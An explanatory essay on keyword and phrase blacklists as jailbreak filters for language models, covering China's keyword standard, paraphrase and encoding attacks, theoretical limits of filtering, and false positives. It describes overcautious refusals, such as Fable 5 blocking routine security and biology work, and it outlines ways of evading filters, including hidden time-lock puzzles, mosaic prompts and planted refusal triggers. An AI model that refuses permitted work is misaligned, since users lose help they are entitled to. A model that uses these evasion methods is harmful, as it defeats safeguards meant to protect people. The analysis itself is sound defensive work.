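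Neither company claims in its documentation that its list defends against jailbreaks, so a customer that relies on one for that purpose is going beyond its documented use.

### Keyword libraries in China

China has written keyword lists into its national standard for generative AI services. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it.

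The main text requires providers to check user input with "keywords, classification models, and other means". A provider must also announce that it will take measures, such as suspending the service, against users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" content. If a model runs on the user's own device, a security module on the device must review the model's output with technologies such as keyword libraries, and update the libraries regularly when the device is online. A keyword list probably suits a phone because it needs little computing power.

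The numbers are in an appendix on how to assess a service:

- The library should have at least 10,000 entries.
- It should cover at least 17 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine concern discrimination, and each needs at least 100.
- The provider should update the library at least once a week.

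The quotas for each risk add up to 2,500 keywords, so a provider can choose the remaining three quarters of the minimum.

The appendix is marked "for reference", and the "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not mandatory. The rules may be stronger in practice than these labels suggest, because the standard supports the government's registration of services that can shape public opinion, and a company that needs to register has a strong reason to meet the suggested numbers. But in a note in the English translation, an editor questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

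These libraries mostly list forbidden subjects rather than jailbreak techniques. They might catch a jailbreak if the harmful request itself contains a listed word. But a requirement for 10,000 keywords on politics, pornography and discrimination is little evidence of protection against questions on biological weapons, for example.

### Why lists miss attacks

An attacker doesn't have to defeat a list in any technical sense. It is enough to avoid the words on it, and there are several general ways of doing so:

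- Rewording. Most sentences have a great many equivalents. If a six-word phrase had five acceptable synonyms for each word, there would be 5⁶ = 15,625 versions, more than either cloud provider allows in one list. One regex could cover them all, but only if its author thought of every synonym.
- Translation. An English list doesn't match the same request in Zulu, so a developer needs a list for every language its model understands.
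- Encoding. Someone can write a request in a cipher or another notation that the model can decode. Normalisation undoes only the changes that the developer anticipated.
- Spreading. A user can split a request over several messages, so that no single message contains a listed phrase. A developer could search the whole conversation, but this doesn't help if the phrase never appears in one piece.

The review by Peng and colleagues gives published examples of each kind, including word games that replace suspicious words and pictures made of typed characters. Many of these also get past classifiers and the models' own refusal training. But a developer can train a classifier to recognise some disguises that weren't in its training data, whereas a blacklist needs a new entry for each one.

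Some harmful requests contain no risky phrases, so they need no disguise. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's researchers got the model to find security flaws by presenting the work as ordinary software maintenance. Blocking the vocabulary of software maintenance would make a coding assistant useless.

### Tests of rewording

The oldest of these tests is now mainly of historical interest. In November 2023, OpenAI apparently added a hidden safeguard to GPT-3.5 that stopped many known jailbreak prompts from working. Shen and colleagues altered the prompts in three ways: translating them into Chinese and back, asking a language model to rephrase them, and adding random typos.

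| Change to the prompts | Average success | Success of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Translation and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Rephrasing by a model (two methods) | 35.9–37.6% | 68.7–71.4% |
| Errors in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Errors in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Errors in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |

On average, an attacker needed fewer than ten attempts to beat the original success rate. The safeguard depended on the exact wording, since random errors don't make a prompt more persuasive. But OpenAI never described the safeguard, so it may have been a classifier or extra training rather than a phrase list.

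Two small studies from 2026 tested actual lists. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), Maiorano put eight regexes in front of a simulated chatbot. They covered well-known jailbreaks such as DAN, commands to ignore earlier instructions, and typed copies of the hidden markers that separate a user's text from the system's. (Maiorano calls the list a "whitelist", although it blocks what it matches.)

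The regexes stopped all six jailbreaks in a fixed test set. Maiorano then tried a wider set of 20 jailbreaks, typical of public benchmarks, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each:

| Test set | Blocked | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 6 of 6 | 100% | – |
| Wider set | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8–42% |
| Paraphrases of the wider set | 5 of 100 | 5% | 2–11% |

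The drop from the first row to the second is the most useful result. The regexes and the six jailbreaks covered mostly the same techniques, so the perfect score showed only that the patterns matched the techniques their author had in mind. A company that tested its filter this way could easily believe it had solved the problem.

Maiorano told Gemini to avoid the original trigger words, which makes the drop from 20% to 5% less surprising. This is a fair test of a blacklist against a determined attacker, but not against the way people usually reword prompts. The 100 paraphrases also came from only 20 originals. Maiorano checked by hand only 15 of the 300 paraphrases in the full experiment, which also covered other kinds of attack, so some paraphrases may no longer have been attacks.

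The simulated chatbot repeats prompts and can't be jailbroken, so these figures measure how often a pattern matched, not how often an attack would have succeeded. Maiorano also put the real Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the filter and found the same block rates. That test counted only error codes and refusals with one set phrase, so it would have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently. The matching rates therefore don't establish that Gemini's own training stopped nothing further.

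In an early run of the same experiment, two stronger sets of defences blocked 98–100% of the attacks because a limit of five requests per second cut off the rapid test traffic. When Maiorano sent the prompts more slowly, the set without a phrase filter blocked none of them. The other set blocked 10% of the originals and 2% of the paraphrases, the same as the regexes alone. Anyone buying a filter based on a single block rate should therefore check whether the filter itself blocked the prompts.

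Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, measured whether attacks on real models succeeded. They tested nine regexes on two small open-weight models with 20 prompts each, half role play and half disguised text. They also tested a reminder in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) to refuse harmful requests however the user framed them.

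| Defence | Success on Mistral-7B | Success on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (10 of 20) | 45% (9 of 20) |
| Nine regexes | 35% (7 of 20) | 25% (5 of 20) |
| Reminder | 10% (2 of 20) | 5% (1 of 20) |

The regexes made a difference of three prompts on one model and four on the other. The reminder did better, probably because it relies on the model's understanding of the request rather than on particular words.

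The study also used a phrase list to count successes. Any answer of at least 50 characters counted as a success unless it matched a stock refusal phrase on the list. The listed phrases had straight apostrophes, but the models sometimes used curly ones, so the list missed some refusals. In the main experiment, at least 80 of the 472 supposed successes were refusals missed for this reason, 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B. Converting curly apostrophes to straight ones before matching would have prevented this error.

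The baseline for Llama is therefore probably too high. In the main experiment, which tested no defences, the attack success rate on this model was 40.8% according to the flawed judge, but 18.4% according to a second judge, a language model that assessed the content of the answers to the same prompts. The regexes may have been credited with blocking prompts that the model would have refused anyway.

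The study also doesn't show which defence is better for ordinary users. The regexes blocked none of ten harmless prompts, but with so few prompts, the true rate of wrongful blocking could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Niloy and Rahaman didn't measure how many harmless requests the models refused because of the reminder.

Neither study is strong enough to give a reliable percentage, but their results agree with the larger 2024 experiment on rapid response, in which regexes worked well on familiar attacks and much less well on altered ones.

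### Can any filter recognise harm?

Some researchers argue that choosing better phrases would not solve the problem. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between syntactic and semantic rules. A syntactic rule concerns a text's form, such as whether it contains a word from a given set. A semantic rule concerns its meaning, such as whether it explains how to commit a crime. Phrase lists enforce syntactic rules, but developers usually want semantic ones.

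The first argument concerns programs, which language models can both read and write. Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, implies that no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. Suppose a filter could always determine whether a program deletes a user's files. For any harmless program *A*, we could write a new program that runs *A* and then deletes the files. The new program deletes them only if *A* finishes, so we could use the filter to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

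Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is right every time. Antivirus programs can't meet that standard either, but people still find them useful.

The second argument covers texts of limited length. Suppose a user can ask the model to write its answer in a code, and the filter can't determine which code the user chose. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a forbidden one in disguise. A filter that must block every possible disguise has to block everything, and the only alternative is to permit everything.

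This argument is logically sound but assumes a convenient code. Only someone who already had a weapon recipe could write a codebook that turned it into a chat about the weather. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker has to choose a code without knowing the answer. The encoded answer would often look like gibberish. A filter could block that, but it would also block harmless codes and data. A filter that reads the prompt together with the answer, like Anthropic's exchange classifier, might also find the instruction to use a code.

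The third argument is the most practical. A user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Many of its parts also have ordinary uses in other software. No filter that judges each conversation separately can stop this, whether it is a list or a classifier. The attacker must know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them, so the method helps experts more than beginners.

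*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion through cryptography. Its argument starts with the filter, which usually has much less computing power than the model it protects. If the filter had as much, the developer could use it as the model.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In the classic version, the creator multiplies two large prime numbers *p* and *q* to get *N*, and the solution is

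*x*^(2^*t*) mod *N*

that is, the remainder after dividing by *N*. As far as anyone knows, a person who has only *N* must start with *x* and square it *t* times, one step after another, and extra computers don't help. The creator knows *p* and *q* and can first replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which makes the calculation fast.

An attacker can lock a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hide the puzzle in a normal-looking prompt. An innocent prompt can be worded in many ways, and its writer chooses among them more or less at random. The attacker instead chooses the wording to encode the puzzle, and the resulting prompt looks just as random as any other. A model with enough time can recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, a much faster filter can't detect that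 the prompt contains one.

Ball and colleagues prove that such a model can exist, but not that current models behave this way. They call the behaviour contrived, since someone would have to build the model to look for hidden puzzles. An agent that can run code might solve one if told to, but the user would normally have to give that instruction openly. They also point out that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum by using a flaw that had seemed theoretical.

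They also prove that, for any model, there could be another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs longer than the model. This result depends on a definition of harm chosen to make harm hard to recognise, so it is more relevant to a business plan with hidden consequences than to a bomb recipe, which an expert can recognise easily.

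All these results apply to classifiers as well as lists, so they are no reason to prefer one to the other. They rule out a guarantee that a filter will never fail, but they don't show how often a good filter fails or how much work an attacker must do to get past it. They are consistent with how well Anthropic's classifiers held up against paid attackers.

They also don't rule out several other defences. Ball and colleagues' results concern filters that work from outside the model, so they don't cover the linear probe in Anthropic's system, which uses the model's internal calculations. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, by limiting who has access and monitoring what users do over time. A developer could also restrict a model to pre-approved answers. That might suit a bank's customer service, but it would defeat the purpose of a general chatbot.

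A phrase blacklist can check without error whether a text contains a given string. It fails only when people treat the string's presence as proof of harm or its absence as proof of safety.

### Where lists are worth using

Blacklists are most useful when the developer knows the exact string it wants to stop. Users have no good reason to type the hidden markers that structure a conversation, so a developer can usually remove or block them. The developer can also put a unique random string in its confidential instructions and block any answer that contains it, which stops the model from repeating that part word for word. A regex can match passwords and card numbers because they follow patterns. A list can also block a copied jailbreak prompt, at least until someone rewrites it.

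Blacklists are also quick to update. Microsoft says a new term takes around five minutes to start working, while a retrained classifier can take days. A developer that learns of a jailbreak spreading online could block its most distinctive phrase within minutes, then remove the entry when the improved classifier is ready.

A list also makes it easy to find out why the filter blocked something. In one example from Microsoft, the service's response includes the matched entry, "bleed", alongside a classifier's severity scores of 2 for hate and 4 for violence. Anyone can judge whether the match on "bleed" was a mistake, but the response includes no reason for the violence score. The developer may prefer to log the matched entry without showing it to users, because attackers who saw it would know which word to change.

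Organisations can exchange lists more easily than classifiers, since a text file works with any model. They can also share an entry without revealing the jailbreak. The sender divides the prompt into overlapping runs of, say, ten words and shares only a hash of each, the short fingerprint described earlier. The recipient hashes incoming prompts in the same way and blocks any with a matching hash. This stops only copies that keep at least ten consecutive words unchanged.

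A list can save computing time as a first stage before a stronger check, such as a classifier. But if a developer sends only matching prompts to the classifier and lets the rest through, the system can't catch any jailbreak the list misses. If the list matches 20% of jailbreaks, as in Maiorano's wider set, the system can catch at most 20%, even with a perfect classifier. The list can block or flag prompts, but every prompt it doesn't block should still go to the classifier.

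If the developer runs both checks on everything, and the list catches a share *r*₁ of jailbreaks and the classifier a share *r*₂, the two together catch

1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)

provided they fail independently. A list that catches 20% would raise a classifier's 90% to 92%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the famous prompts on a list are also the ones that a classifier is most likely to have seen in training. For a developer with a good classifier, the list's main contribution is to cover the first hours of a new attack.

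## What phrase blacklists block by mistake

Even a blacklist that runs for only a few hours will block innocent people, because attackers use the same words as everyone else. A nurse may ask which dose of a painkiller is lethal in order to avoid giving it. Novelists write about bombs, security analysts paste ransom notes into chatbots, and moderators ask whether a slur breaks a forum's rules. A stalking victim who wants help with a police report may have to quote the threats word for word.

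### Why most matches are false alarms

Attacks are also rare compared with ordinary prompts. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and a blacklist blocks 20% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless prompts. It would block 20 attacks and about 1,000 harmless prompts, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct.

In general, if a share π of prompts are attacks, and the list matches a share *r* of attacks and a share *f* of harmless prompts, then

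share of blocks that are correct = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

A match is still evidence of an attack, because in the example an attack is 200 times as likely to match as a harmless prompt. But the odds that a given prompt is an attack start at 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by 200 only raises them to about 1 to 50.

Whether it is worth wrongly blocking 50 prompts to stop one attack depends on the attack. Most people would probably accept it to stop someone getting help with a pathogen, but not to stop a rude joke. The trade-off is also worse than it looks, because a blocked attacker can reword the prompt and try again, while a nurse with a legitimate question may give up.

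The result changes a lot if a match only sends the prompt to a second check, such as a classifier. Say the classifier catches 90% of the attacks it sees:

| What happens after a match | Attacks stopped | Harmless prompts blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list blocks the prompt | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| A classifier decides, and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless prompts it sees | 18 | 10 | 64% |
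| A classifier decides, and wrongly blocks 10% of them | 18 | 100 | 15% |

The last row may be closer to reality. Every prompt that reaches the classifier contains a risky phrase, so these prompts are harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

The 80 attacks that the list missed still need checking. If the developer ran the same classifier on all the other prompts and it wrongly blocked 1% of them, about 10,000 harmless prompts would be blocked. The developer would do better to treat a match as one piece of evidence among several, using a strict threshold for prompts that match the list and a more lenient one for the rest.

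A second check can also run after the model answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, the system asks Claude to assess the conversation and give the type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence reason. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

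The comparison is with another classifier, so it can't show how often both were wrong. A 1% rate would also mean about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, which is far too many for automatic blocking. That rate is much more acceptable for sorting conversations so that people read the worst ones first, because a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but the user still gets an answer.

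### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, then stop with an error message. People soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

ChatGPT had made false claims about some of these people. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he was guilty in a bribery case in which he had been the whistleblower. It had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, a law professor.

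OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. That name worked again within days, but others stayed blocked longer. The company didn't explain how the tool worked, though responses stopped abruptly at the exact name, as they would if a phrase list were filtering the output.

Blocking a name stops a model from repeating a libel about that person, but it also stops every true statement that names them or anyone else with the same name. For example, a teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class register while it blocked that name.

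### A word list that removed some groups more than others

A blacklist's mistakes affect some people more than others. The best evidence for this comes from training data rather than a chatbot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a huge collection of English web pages that Google used to train language models. C4's creators had removed every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

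The list cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, roughly three times as many as the pages that stayed.

Long texts have more chances to contain a listed word. If each word has a probability *q* of causing a false match, independently of the others, a text of *n* words has a false match with probability

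1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If the chance *q* of a false match at each word is one in 100,000, a blacklist would mistakenly block 0.1% of 100-word questions but 9.5% of 10,000-word documents. A list that rarely blocks short chats by mistake could therefore regularly block someone who uploads contracts or medical records.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law and politics.

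Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned any other identity the researchers searched for. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Some of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. By that count, most of the sampled pages were the kind of material the blacklist was meant to remove.

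The differences between dialects were greater. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The researchers didn't know who wrote the pages, so they used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets, to assign each page to a dialect by its vocabulary. Words on the list may have affected how the model classified some pages, in which case the true gap would be smaller but probably wouldn't disappear.

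African American English makes up only 0.07% of the final pages in C4. Without the list, the share would still have been only about 0.11%, so nearly all of the shortage came from the web pages collected, the other filters or the dialect model itself.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build training data, partly because the meaning of a "bad" word depends on who says it and to whom. A chatbot filter would have the same problem. If it blocks a slur, it will stop racists, but also people who use the word among themselves and people who want advice after someone shouted it at them. Developers can check for this before deploying a list by measuring false positives separately for each dialect and group. A single average would hide the problem because a small group's prompts barely affect it.

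### Trained filters that react to words

A classifier can overfit to single words. If "bomb" appears mostly in the harmful half of its training examples, the word alone may push a harmless prompt over the threshold. The classifier then makes the same mistakes as a blacklist, but they are harder to trace because there is no list to check. Refusal training can cause the same problem.

Researchers test for this with harmless prompts that contain alarming words. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also has 200 similar but unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. In one configuration, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

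People wrote the XSTest prompts by hand, which limits their number. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having language models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that look similar, and having other models check the results. It contains 80,000 such prompts, about 1,000 of them especially difficult, plus 600 harmful ones for comparison. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (the rank correlation was nearly 0.9), so many of the models that seemed safest were simply more reluctant to answer.

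*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) tested filters against prompt injection on its NotInject dataset, which consists of 339 harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words common in attacks, such as "ignore". The accuracy of leading filters fell to around 60%, which means they wrongly flagged about four in ten of the prompts.

Li and Liu also found a fairly simple remedy. They fed the filter single tokens to see which ones it flagged on their own, had a language model write harmless sentences containing those tokens, and added the sentences to the filter's training data. Developers can't repair a blacklist this way because it can't be trained to recognise harmless uses of a word. They can only delete the entry or add exceptions by hand.

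The models in these three tests are old, but users made the same complaint about Fable 5 in June 2026. The security researcher Matt Suiche said its filter "seems to be keyword based", according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. A request for secure code was enough to get a user moved to a weaker model. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that editing the résumé of an application security architect triggered the filter. An immunologist complained that it treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the magazine CSO that the system also rerouted his routine work on incident response and forensics.

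These complaints don't prove that the classifier relied on keywords. A filter that blocks a whole subject looks much the same to users, and Anthropic had chosen to use such a filter for biology. The security cases look more like mistakes, because Anthropic publicly lists secure coding and incident response as benign uses that its classifiers are not intended to block.

The blocks also hindered people trying to measure the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. This rate was higher than ordinary users saw, probably because such exams contain a lot of advanced biology and chemistry.

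### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some of Fable 5's false positives were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores every clearly harmful request at 0.8 or higher. If the developer blocks requests that score 0.8 or higher, an attacker whose request scores 0.8 can get through with a wording that lowers the score even slightly. If the developer blocks from 0.5 instead, the attacker has to lower the score by more than 0.3, but the filter also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

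A wide margin also produces more of the mild jailbreaks that unlock only harmless requests, which makes serious reports harder to pick out.

Anthropic reduced the effect of mistaken blocks by sending blocked requests to a weaker Claude model instead of refusing them. The weaker model may answer a question about a lab result just as well, but a user with a difficult research problem loses the stronger model's ability, which they were paying for.

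The company said it accepted these mistaken blocks because a narrower biology filter would have taken weeks longer to build, and it preferred to release the model for everyone else in the meantime. That is a reasonable argument for using the broad filter temporarily, but it would be a poor one for keeping it, since biologists and doctors were among the people with the most to gain from the model.

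The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report at first made the problem worse by blocking more harmless coding requests. Anthropic has not published the size of the increase. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already found the first release too restrictive.

Anthropic later narrowed its biology filter, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes. The company rewrote its rules for permitted and blocked content to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then generated new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Most questions about symptoms and lab results now get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular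 design still go to a weaker model.

Fable 5.1 followed in September, as Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes, and Fable 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the company's early figures for Fable 5.2.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 | More harmless coding requests blocked |
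| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

If the reductions multiply, Fable 5.2 blocks about 84% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5 did in the summer (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), and about 91% fewer biology requests than at launch (1 − 0.15 × 0.6). These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and in different units.

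Fable 5.1 blocks less partly because Anthropic decided to let it search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, so not all of the improvement came from better judgement. Requests that were correctly blocked under the old policy are now allowed. A fall in the number of blocks also doesn't measure how many of the remaining ones are mistakes.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, much of the original margin became unnecessary once the classifier could draw finer distinctions. Retraining can teach a classifier to draw them, but loosening a phrase list lets through some of the attacks it used to catch.

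### Phrases planted to cause a refusal

Someone can also cause a false positive on purpose. AI agents read web pages, emails, code and documents that strangers wrote. If one of these contains a blacklisted phrase, the agent may stop, even though its user made an ordinary request. Unlike an indirect prompt injection, this works even if the model ignores instructions from strangers, because the filter only has to match the phrase.

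ChatGPT's block on certain names was an early example. Ars Technica reported in December 2024 that the prompt engineer Riley Goodside had interrupted a ChatGPT session with an image containing one of those names, "David Mayer", in faint, barely legible type. A website owner could presumably have used the name to stop ChatGPT from reading a page.

The same trick could do more damage than making a web page unreadable. A malicious program's author could add alarming text to the code so that an AI security tool refuses to analyse it. Someone could plant a sentence in a shared document that stops a company's agent every time it opens the file. If a provider also suspends accounts after repeated matches, as China's standard allows for illegal input, an innocent user could lose access because of text they pasted without reading.

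A published blacklist would therefore show attackers which words to avoid and which to plant. Keeping the list secret gives only limited protection, because anyone can test a suspected phrase by checking whether the chatbot stops. ChatGPT's users found the blocked names by trial and error.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with restrictions on helping to develop rival AI models, and at first it didn't tell users when a restriction had been applied. The company expected the restrictions to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It made the restrictions visible within days and called the original choice "the wrong tradeoff". A developer that hides its filter also learns less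 about its errors, because users can't report a mistake if they don't know the filter intervened.

A reasonable compromise is to tell users that a filter acted and what kind of harm it targets, but not which phrase matched. The developer can keep the list's entries private while publishing its categories, the false positive rate for each, and a way to appeal.

Developers that exchange lists face the same risk on a larger scale, since a phrase that works against one member's filter would work against all of them. Sharing hashes instead of phrases protects long entries much better than short ones, because an attacker can hash every word in a dictionary and look for matches but is unlikely to guess ten consecutive words of an unpublished jailbreak. Long entries also cause fewer accidental blocks, so they are better to share.

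The developer can limit the damage further by treating a blacklisted phrase in a retrieved document differently from one that the user typed. The agent could skip the passage containing the phrase, finish the rest of the task and tell the user what it left out. Telling the user is essential, because otherwise someone could hide an unfavourable clause in a contract by planting a blacklisted phrase beside it.
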